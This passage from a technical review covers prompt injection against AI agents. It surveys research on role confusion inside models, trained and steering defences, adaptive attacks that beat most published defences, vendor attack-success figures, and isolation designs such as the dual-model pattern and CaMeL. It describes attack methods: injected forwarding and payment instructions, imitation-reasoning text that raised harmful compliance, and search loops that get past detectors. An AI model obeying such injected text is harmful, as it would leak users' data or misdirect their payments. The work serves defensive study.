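However, this kind of claim is easy to check. The harness records everything the user types to the agent, and an email account normally keeps its owner's sent messages. The test ruled out the simplest check, asking the user, because the system prompt told the agent to send messages directly without doing so. The 96.7% figure is therefore strong evidence that the model confused a claim about the user with an instruction from the user, but weaker evidence that an agent could not have told them apart.

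Some cases are harder. Suppose the plumber's email gives a new bank account. The plumber may have changed banks, or a thief may have taken over the plumber's mailbox and sent an identical message from the same address. Nothing in the user's mailbox would show which had happened.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a short theorem about such pairs. Let o be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including its memory, the conversation so far and the results of any checks. Let p be the probability that it pays after observing o. Since o is the same in both versions, p must be the same too. The agent pays the thief with probability p and wrongly refuses the plumber with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates satisfy

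p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays 90% of the time in this situation will pay nine thieves in ten and refuse one honest plumber in ten. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more. This step is sound, and better training can't remove this limit, because a model can base its decision only on its input. The same limit would apply to a human bookkeeper with the same information.

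The remaining premise is that agents will keep meeting pairs like this. The theorem does not prove it, as its appendix acknowledges. Whether such a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. If the agent called the plumber on a known telephone number, it could tell the two versions apart, and the theorem would no longer apply to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them, so a fully autonomous agent will always face the trade-off.

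This is the weakest part of the argument. An attacker can make unlimited claims, but an agent usually has a limited number of ways to do serious damage, and developers can attach checks to these actions. A rule that the user must confirm any payment to a new account works whatever story an attacker puts in the email. But confirming payments takes up the user's time, and an agent that has to ask is no longer fully autonomous. The conclusion is more convincing for agents that work for hours without a human to consult.

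The theorem rules out complete security that blocks nothing legitimate, but it still allows a guarantee against one of the two errors. An agent that never pays a new account because of an email has p = 0, so it pays no thieves, but it also refuses legitimate requests from plumbers who have changed banks. Ordinary software can guarantee p = 0 for an action by refusing to carry it out. Training can make p very small for the attacks that developers have tried, but it can't guarantee p = 0 for every email that someone might write.

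### Whether the model recognises the source

Even when the rule gives a clear answer, the model can't apply it without knowing who wrote each piece of text. Ye and colleagues note that when researchers move an instruction from one role to another, the model's output often stays the same. They also cite *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data? And What Do We Even Mean By That?* (Zverev et al., 2025) as evidence that models are poor at separating instructions from data.

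These studies measure only behaviour, so they leave two possible explanations when a model obeys an instruction planted in a web page. The model may correctly identify the source and follow the instruction anyway, or it may wrongly attribute the instruction to the user. In the second case, the model could have learned the ranking perfectly and still obey the attacker, because it would give the attacker's instruction the user's priority.

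To find out which, Ye and colleagues built role probes. These are small classifiers that predict a text's role from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn to detect style instead of tags, because users' messages have user tags and also sound like users. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of web text that contained no instructions and wrapped each passage in five different tags in turn, for system, user, tool, the assistant's answer and the model's private reasoning. Because the words were identical each time, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations.

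Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to 200 real conversations on four open models. When users' messages had the correct tags, the probes classified them as user text with high probability. When the same messages were put in tool tags, as if the text had come from a web page, the probability of user text stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of tool text never exceeded 20%. If the tags determined how the model represented the text, the probability of user text should have fallen to about zero.

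The same happened with the text of a model's own reasoning. In a conversation about gardening, the probe gave this text an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the right tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation in user tags. Since the probes had learned only from the effect of tags, this suggests that the model represents text that sounds like reasoning much as it represents text tagged as reasoning, and that style has more influence than tags when the two conflict.

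Ye and colleagues also checked whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. They wrote 212 framings for one fixed command, which told an agent to send a private file to an outsider, and placed them in web pages that the agent had to summarise. Before the model generated anything, the probe measured how strongly the command itself registered as user text. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring band and 70% of the time in the highest. The relationship also held among framings that claimed the same role.

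This result alone does not prove that confusion about roles causes the agent to obey, because a framing could raise a command's score and make the command more effective for some other reason. A related experiment gives better evidence of cause. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning got models to comply with harmful requests 61% of the time. When Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase the text, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell to 10%. The average probability that the probe assigned to reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%.

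Models are also known to give the system message less weight as it gets longer, and probe results may explain why. The later a token came in the prompt, the less it registered as system text, and inserting new system tags along the way made no difference. If an operator writes several pages of rules, the model may therefore give the last few much less priority.

The probes may not give a complete account of how these models work. Ye and colleagues applied them to models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. A probe of this kind also detects only one sort of pattern in the activations, and a model might represent the tags in some other form. Most of the models they attacked did have some defence against ordinary injections in web pages, which succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against every model but one until the injections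 included imitation reasoning.

Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memory of familiar attacks. On their account, a model that has seen many injected requests to upload private files learns to refuse such requests, wherever they come from. It will then miss unfamiliar kinds of attack, and may also refuse users who really want to upload a file. However, Guo and colleagues found gains on types of task outside their training data, which suggests that training can teach something broader than a list of attacks. Researchers could help settle this by using role probes to compare a model's activations before and after the training.

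### Marking the source inside the model

A tag at the start of a long email may have too little influence on the words that follow, and one remedy is to mark every token. Before processing a token, a model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Instructional Segment Embedding, a method from Wu and colleagues, adds another set of learned numbers for the role the token came from, as Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. The word "send" is then represented by different numbers in an email than in the user's request. ASIDE, a method from Zverev and colleagues, also tries to separate instructions from data through the embeddings.

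The harness sets the mark, so an attacker who controls only the words of an email cannot change it. But the rest of the model still has to learn what the mark means and give it more weight than the style of the text. Bolliger and Jäger's model had marks of this kind and still got more than a quarter of conflicts between adjacent levels wrong.

Zeng and colleagues take a different approach, called V-Steer, which needs no training. It changes a model's internal calculations while the model is running. Language models contain many attention heads, components that combine information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token t, a head calculates a weight αₜ and a list of numbers vₜ, called the value. Its output is the weighted sum of the values. V-Steer multiplies each value by a factor mₜ, so that the output becomes

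o = Σ αₜ mₜ vₜ

The software first needs the higher-priority passage and the passage that conflicts with it to be identified. It then runs the model once over the prompt and estimates how much each passage contributes, through each head, to the first token of the answer. In heads where the lower-priority passage contributes more, it sets mₜ above 1 for the higher-priority passage and below 1 for the other, and leaves all other tokens unchanged. The model stores these values and reuses them for the rest of the answer, so generation is hardly any slower.

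V-Steer has a large effect on simple conflicts, such as when the system message requires an answer in English and the user's message requires French. In one version of a test of such conflicts, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system message in 4.9% of cases without V-Steer and 92.0% with it. Adding a sentence to the system message that told the model it must always follow the constraint raised the figure only to 31.7%. Across three models and several versions of the test, V-Steer raised the rate from below 18% to between 70.2% and 92.0%.

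V-Steer is harder to use against an injection, because it assumes that the software can already locate two separate passages that contradict each other. Using a cruder method to locate them usually made little difference to accuracy, but in one test on an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 49.0%. The request to send a copy of the invoice contradicts nothing, so the software would have no such pair to find. It could weaken the influence of the whole email instead, but that would presumably also weaken the influence of the account number and the amount.

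All these methods also leave the email in the input of the model that chooses the agent's actions. If u is the trusted text and d is the untrusted text, the model's choice is some function f(u, d). Training, embeddings and steering all change f, in the hope that d will no longer influence the choice. But there are far too many possible emails to test, and nobody can yet prove from a large model's weights that none of them would change its choice. Isolation by software removes d from the input, so the choice depends only on u. An attacker therefore can't affect it by writing a more convincing email, even if the model is bad at recognising sources.

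Even a model that ranked every label correctly would fail if the labels were wrong. *When Context Gets Root* found that the software around coding agents sometimes mislabels text from a tool result by re-inserting it later as a user or system message.

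## How trained defences fare against attackers who adapt

Developers can't test a model on every possible email, so they estimate how well a trained defence works by attacking it with a sample of injections. The estimate depends heavily on whether whoever writes the injections has seen the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-5 Mini, the model that Guo and colleagues later used for IH-Challenge, on a set of AgentDojo tasks. AgentDojo's standard injection, which always has the same wording, never succeeded, while a program that revised its injections after each attempt succeeded in 75% of cases.

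### Why a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide

A static test gives an average. Let A be the list of attacks, and let w(a) be 1 if attack a works on the model and 0 if it does not. The test reports

(1/|A|) Σ w(a), summed over the attacks in A

An attacker needs only one text that works. With k attempts, the attacker succeeds if

max( w(a₁), w(a₂), …, w(aₖ) ) = 1

and can choose each attempt after seeing how the earlier ones failed. None of these texts has to be in A. A developer can bring the average down to zero by teaching the model to ignore anything that resembles the list, and w may stay the same for every other text.

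A defence's score on a sample of attacks is less informative than a score in most other uses of machine learning, where new cases come from the same source as the sample, because an attacker deliberately looks for cases unlike the sample. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

The same problem arose earlier with image classifiers, where an attacker slightly alters a picture so that a program misidentifies it. Simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences worse than that of image classifiers a decade ago, because papers tend to reuse old attack prompts or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence.

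### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Two were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten dealt with prompt injection. Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing texts, scoring how close each came to working, and using the most promising ones to write the next.

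The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which token changes would help the attack, but they were unreliable on text and were used against only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training gets five rounds to improve each injection, and its weights change as it learns what works. The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts, has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some of them, and has another model score the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per case. Finally, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls while it processed their text.

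Most of the twelve defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Against whichever attack the researchers thought most promising, most of them failed more than 90% of the time. Some of the AgentDojo results were as follows:

| Model and defence | Utility | Static attack | Search attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
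| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign training | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The search column counts a case as a successful attack if any attempt worked, and the median number of attempts excludes cases where none did. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% on their own selection of tasks. The search attack raised this to 96%. Training increased the median number of attempts from 14 to 37, but an automated attacker can easily make 23 more attempts.

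The researchers used StruQ's original test, in which an attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of answering the user. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case they tried. Most of its injections were written in ordinary words that imitated the system's style. StruQ's front end deletes forged delimiters but cannot remove this imitation, and role probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that style can influence a model more than the tags do.

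Defences that add text to the prompt did no better. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. MELON instead runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. The search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

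Other groups have broken the trained defences too. Narisetty and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues, whose optimised attacks succeeded against SecAlign 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another, and against StruQ at least 80% of the time on both. They also cite Pandya and colleagues, whose attacks reached success rates of up to 85–95% on unseen prompts against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

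### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 scenarios, each of which paired a model with a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

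Even so, the success rate per submission was often very low. When GPT-5 Mini ran with Spotlighting, between 0.4% and 0.9% of submissions worked, depending on how long the model reasoned. If a developer published only this rate, the defence would look excellent, even though participants had beaten it.

### What the results leave open

The twelve results can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on the benchmark from its own paper, sometimes with others added. StruQ's failure to keep a phrase out of an answer, for example, is not comparable with Meta-SecAlign's failure to prevent a harmful tool call. The AgentDojo attacks used 80 cases from the Slack, travel and workspace environments. The researchers left out banking because they considered it less realistic for agents today. An attack counted as successful even if the agent then failed the user's own task, a failure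 the user might notice.

The attackers were allowed many attempts and given plenty of feedback, including the confidence score of any detector, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Someone who emails a stranger's agent rarely sees such feedback, but an attacker can get it by practising on a copy of the agent. The limit of 800 attempts probably matters less than it seems, since the median attempts in the table are all below 60.

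They did not test designs that fix the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks they chose were certain to fail against them. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. The paper is therefore evidence against model-level defences only. No comparable study has yet tested isolation, although Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of adaptive attacks against software rules on tool calls, and the rules held.

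### Generating attacks during training

Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign on training with attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. If L(θ, a) is the model's loss on attack a when its weights are θ, such training looks for

min over θ of the average of L(θ, a), for a in A

In work on image classifiers, this kind of training failed whenever attackers adapted. Only robust optimisation gave meaningful protection. It looks for

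min over θ of the maximum of L(θ, a), over all allowed attacks a

IH-Challenge approximates this maximum by running its language-model attacker inside the training loop, so the criticism of fixed attacks doesn't apply to it. The hired testers' lower success rate against the trained model suggests that the approach helps. But image researchers had an easier problem, because they usually allowed only tiny changes to a picture's pixels and could use calculus to find a good direction for those changes. An injection can be any text, and no known method reliably finds the worst one. The "maximum" in the formula is therefore only the worst attack that the training attacker found, and even for images the protection covers only the kinds of attack used in training.

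The developer also has to stop training at some point and release the model, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues say that even a good test cannot prove a defence secure. They advise developers not to treat the paper's attacks as a target to train against.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5, it published success rates for repeated attacks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, with ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or 99%, with a hundred. The measured rate is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred.

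The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% works with probability 7.5%, then the overall success rate is 4.7% for one attempt, 34.0% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The 37% and 7.5% were chosen to match the observed rates for one and a hundred attempts, but the observed rate for ten was not used in the fit, and the prediction is within half a point of it. Other mixtures could also fit, and a new attack might work in scenarios where every attack in this collection failed.

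The test was partly static because the hundred attempts came from an existing collection of attacks. In the system card for Opus 4.5, the report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explains that the security company Gray Swan took attacks that experts had refined against various leading models and selected those that worked on several of them.

Anthropic describes two versions of this test, one with only indirect injections and one that adds jailbreaks and direct injections, where the user is the attacker. The 63.0% almost certainly comes from the wider version. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 16.5% against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts with indirect injections alone, following some corrections to the grading. This figure is more relevant to an agent that reads email from strangers. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the 63.0%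 series to an adaptive coding test, but the results of that test were different. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 10.0% of scenarios after 200 attempts when the model reasoned before acting, and in 17.5% when it did not.

The same two cards show how much the results depend on the attacker. In November 2025, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program, Shade, made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5 and never succeeded, while the model operated a computer through the screen with extended thinking (reasoning before it acts) switched on. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger version, which succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the stronger attacker had trained against Claude and its injections were always easy for the model to come across.

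### What developers reported in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a new Gray Swan test, built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and other developers. The test has 28 scenarios in which an injection is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment, and uses 1,130 attacks that people found during a competition. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

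These attacks did not adapt to Opus 5. Anthropic also reports three tests with adaptive attackers, shown here for Opus 5 with extended thinking:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

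In the coding test, attackers succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. In the computer test, a similar rate came from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The rate per attempt doesn't show whether a model has one bad weakness or many small ones, so a reader needs both columns. The coding attacker had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

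The Decoder reported the browsing result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 had no broken scenarios only with auto mode, in which a detector checks what the agent reads and another model blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode also reduced Claude Mythos 5's broken scenarios from 71 to none, so much of the result is due to the safeguards rather than Opus 5's training. Professional testers produced the attacks, but Anthropic does not describe any attempt to rewrite them to get past auto mode, and Nasr and colleagues broke detectors as well as other defences. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero failures would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%.

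OpenAI added its own results to the GPT-5.6 system card in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against the GPT-5.6 model Sol. Injections in content that an agent processes succeeded far more often, on average 3.77% of the time for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the other models in the family. Gray Swan's test ranked the three in the opposite order, with attack success rates after fifteen attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The tests evidently measure different kinds of robustness to injection, so one company's figures are not a sound basis for choosing between models.

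### What would be adequate

Suppose an agent reads 5,000 untrusted items a day for a company, and an attacker has written five of them. This makes 1,825 attempts a year. At 0.2% per attempt, the best figure in Gray Swan's test, the company should expect between three and four successful injections a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.998¹⁸²⁵ ≈ 97%

To keep that chance down to 1%, the company would need attacks to succeed no more than about once in 180,000 attempts, a rate some 360 times lower. Showing with 95% confidence that a model had reached this level would take about 540,000 representative attempts with no successes, whereas the browsing test included 1,290 attempts.

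Treating attempts as independent overstates the risk if the attacker keeps trying the same task, since some scenarios resist repeated attempts. It may also understate the risk, because an attacker can practise elsewhere and send only the text that worked. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This makes practice less useful, though many of the attacks in these tests were chosen because they worked on several models.

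Developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Anthropic measured a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in an earlier browser test with improved safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Narisetty and colleagues note.

The risk is much lower for an agent that nobody is targeting. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly eight public web pages in a million. An agent that read 5,000 random pages a day would meet about 15 injections a year, most of them harmless. If it obeyed 0.2% of them, it would obey one about every 34 years. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi thought in 2025 that agents were relying on not being targeted, because few people were yet trying hard to attack them.

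## How isolation separates planning from untrusted text

Isolation keeps the attacker's email away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. The agent can still use its facts, such as an account number, but only as values in actions that the model chose without reading the email.

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, define this property precisely. Let q be the user's request and π a sequence of actions. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of everything the agent could read, with the same trusted information but different untrusted information. The system has the property if, for every such pair and every π,

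Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Suppose two mailboxes are identical except that one contains the plumber's genuine email and the other contains an attacker's. The agent's actions may vary between runs because language models vary at random, but each sequence of actions is equally likely with either mailbox. Nothing the attacker writes can therefore make the agent more likely to forward the user's mail. The email can still determine the values that the actions use, because an action in π refers to each value by its source, for example "the account number found in step 2".

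This holds for every possible email, but the agent can still choose badly, because a planner that reads only trusted text can misunderstand the user.

Some systems meet a looser standard, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. The agent has to follow a plan made from trusted information, but untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches it takes. For example, the plan might be to pay the invoice if it is under £500 and otherwise to ask the user. The plumber's email then influences whether the agent pays or asks, which the stricter definition rules out, but the email can't make the agent do anything outside the plan.

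### Filters, sandboxes and action policies

Several other defences also work outside the model and are easy to mistake for isolation. A filter, for example, tries to catch injections in incoming text before the agent reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that filters make attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive both the filter and the agent, but can't guarantee to stop every attack. Any injection that gets past the filter enters the prompt of the model that chooses the actions.

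A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, for example by running its code on a machine that holds none of the user's files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent where possible. But a sandboxed agent still reads the injection and decides what to do within its limits. An agent that pays bills also needs access to a real bank account.

Developers can also separate an agent's applications from one another. IsolateGPT does this by giving each application its own copy of the model, while a central hub plans the work and passes it to them. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious application's output could still hijack the part of the hub that manages execution. The applications couldn't read each other's data, but untrusted text still reached a component that controlled what the agent did next.

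Action policies are the hardest to tell apart from isolation because, like isolation, they are enforced by ordinary software and can give firm guarantees. An action policy is a set of rules on which tool calls an agent may make and with which arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every call against such rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions, such as a fixed recipient. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, after a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and carries on with the user's task.

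In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list asks the agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent obeys and requests a tool call to send the email. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

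Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An injection could mislead this model too. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

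A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approval setting in that test accepted every change, so the result reflects how well the model wrote the rules, not the effect of requiring approval. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

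Progent does not provide isolation, because the model that chooses the actions still reads the injection, and the attacker can influence any choice the rules leave open. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in the plumber's email. Because the user hasn't given an account number, the rules might allow payments to any account. If an attacker injected an instruction to make a second payment to someone else, the rules would allow that too. An isolated planner would have decided on one payment without reading the email, so the attacker could not add another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions the task requires.

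### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (April 2023) proposed the design that later isolation systems build on. It divides the agent into two models and a piece of ordinary software. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and cannot call tools.

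In Willison's design, software called the controller runs the tools and stores each result in a named variable. The planner receives only the variable's name. It can instruct the controller to put the contents into an email, or to pass them to the quarantined model with a question, but it never reads them. Willison designed the system on the assumption that the quarantined model might "go rogue at any moment".

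The planner and the quarantined model can be two copies of the same model, as long as they have separate conversations. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.2 for both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a programming language in which a program can isolate untrusted text with a single model. The program copies a conversation, lets the model read the untrusted text in the copy, keeps the labelled answer and discards the copy, so the original conversation never contains the untrusted text.

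### The plumber's invoice, step by step

Suppose the user again types "find the plumber's latest email and pay the invoice in it". From this request and the descriptions of its tools, the planner might produce these steps:

```
VAR1 = search_mail(sender: "plumber", newest: 1)
VAR2 = quarantined_model("Find the account number", VAR1)
VAR3 = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", VAR1)
pay(account: VAR2, amount: VAR3)
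show_user("Invoice paid. Amount:", VAR3)
```

The controller carries them out in order:

| Step | What the controller does | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the mailbox and stores the email in VAR1 | VAR1 exists |
| 2 | Gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer in VAR2 | VAR2 exists |
| 3 | Asks for the amount in the same way and stores it in VAR3 | VAR3 exists |
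| 4 | Puts the contents of VAR2 and VAR3 into a payment and sends it to the bank | The payment step has finished |
| 5 | Fills in the amount and shows the message to the user | Nothing more |

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward all mail to a stranger, and the quarantined model follows it. The model has no tools and can only produce text, so it might write a well-formed call to forward the mail. In an ordinary agent, the harness would find that call in the model's output and run it. Here, the controller never checks the quarantined model's output for tool calls. It stores the text in VAR2 as the answer to the question about the account number.

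The planner doesn't read VAR2, so its next step is still the payment. The controller fills in the account number with the contents of VAR2, a sentence about forwarding mail, and sends the payment to the bank, which presumably rejects it. The bill goes unpaid, but the agent doesn't forward any mail.

To have the mail forwarded, the attacker would need to add a forwarding call to the plan, but the planner writes the plan from text that the attacker can't change. The plan protects the agent much as a parameterised query protects a database. It fixes the structure of the task, and the email's contents can only fill the slots for the account number and the amount. This design doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a false account number.

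Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner never reads the quarantined model's answers. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those words and pass it to the planner. The planner can then treat an invoice differently from a reminder. An injection could make the quarantined model choose the wrong word, but it can't send the planner a new instruction this way.

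The protection depends on the controller making no other exceptions. A developer who later gave the planner free-text summaries of emails, perhaps to make its replies more natural, would expose it to the attacker's words. Willison warned about this kind of mistake and about chaining models together, since a quarantined model's output from an injected email may itself contain an injection. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and worse to use.

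### Letting the planner read trusted results

Willison does not specify how the software should decide which content is safe for the planner to read. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao address this with f-secure, a system that labels every piece of information as trusted or untrusted. Anything from the user or the system itself is trusted. Outside information is untrusted unless the user has chosen to trust its source, such as colleagues at the same company.

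In f-secure, the planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format that specifies the instruction, the tool or model that will carry it out, its input and its expected output. The planner refers to an earlier result by the number of the step that produced it. When the planner needs to read a result, a security monitor checks the label on each part and releases only the trusted parts. A separate rule-based executor carries out each step and can use only the tool and data that the step names.

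For example, a user asks the agent to read emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from trusted colleagues and one from an attacker that instructs the agent to send the budgets elsewhere. The planner reads the colleagues' emails because it needs their figures to decide whether to notify the manager, but the monitor withholds the attacker's email.

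When the agent combines information, the result takes the label of its least trusted part. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to add a file of medical studies from an outside database to the user's own clinical notes and send the result to a doctor. The outside file contains an injection. f-secure labels the combined file untrusted even though the agent created it, so the planner can have it sent without reading it.

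Wu and colleagues prove that f-secure satisfies the strict definition of isolation. Their proof assumes that untrusted text could make a model do anything, so it doesn't depend on how well the models resist injections and still holds if a developer replaces them. They exclude attacks that make a component fail. This may leave a small gap, because an attacker might be able to make a step fail by sending a malformed file, and f-secure would then ask the planner for a different step.

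### Programs with labelled values

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, has the planner write a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the program is in a restricted form of Python, and that CaMeL's own interpreter runs it, calling the tools and the quarantined model as needed. For the plumber's invoice, the program might be:

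```
email = search_mail(sender="plumber", newest=1)
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email, Invoice)
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The word `Invoice` on the second line sets the form of the answer, here an account number and an amount. The restrictions on the language help the interpreter keep track of where each value goes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) mentions, for example, that the planner can't define its own functions. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs, so CaMeL meets the looser standard of control-flow integrity.

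To protect the data flow as well as the control flow, CaMeL attaches a provenance label to every value. The label records the value's sources and permitted readers. In the program above, the account number's sources include the plumber's email and the quarantined model. When the program calculates a value from several others, the interpreter records that it depends on all of them.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs an action policy, a short Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels. It returns either "allow" or "deny", with a reason. In outline, a policy for payments might be:

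```
if the account number came only from the user or the saved payees:
    allow
otherwise:
    deny, "the account number came from an email"
```

This policy would keep an attacker's email from supplying the account number, but it would also stop the agent from paying a new plumber. An operator might prefer that the software ask the user in such cases. Policies can also use the list of readers to restrict where the agent sends information. For example, if the quarantined model summarises a private document, a policy can prevent the agent from emailing the summary to anyone who was not allowed to read the original.

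Because the whole program exists before any of it runs, other software can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension, CaMeLoT, that does this. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point that the program can reach and every route between those points. A tool called a model checker then tests all the routes against rules such as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

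AG means "at every point on every route", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted text. Under this rule, CaMeLoT would reject the invoice program before the agent opened the mailbox, then show the planner the route that broke the rule and prompt it for a different program.

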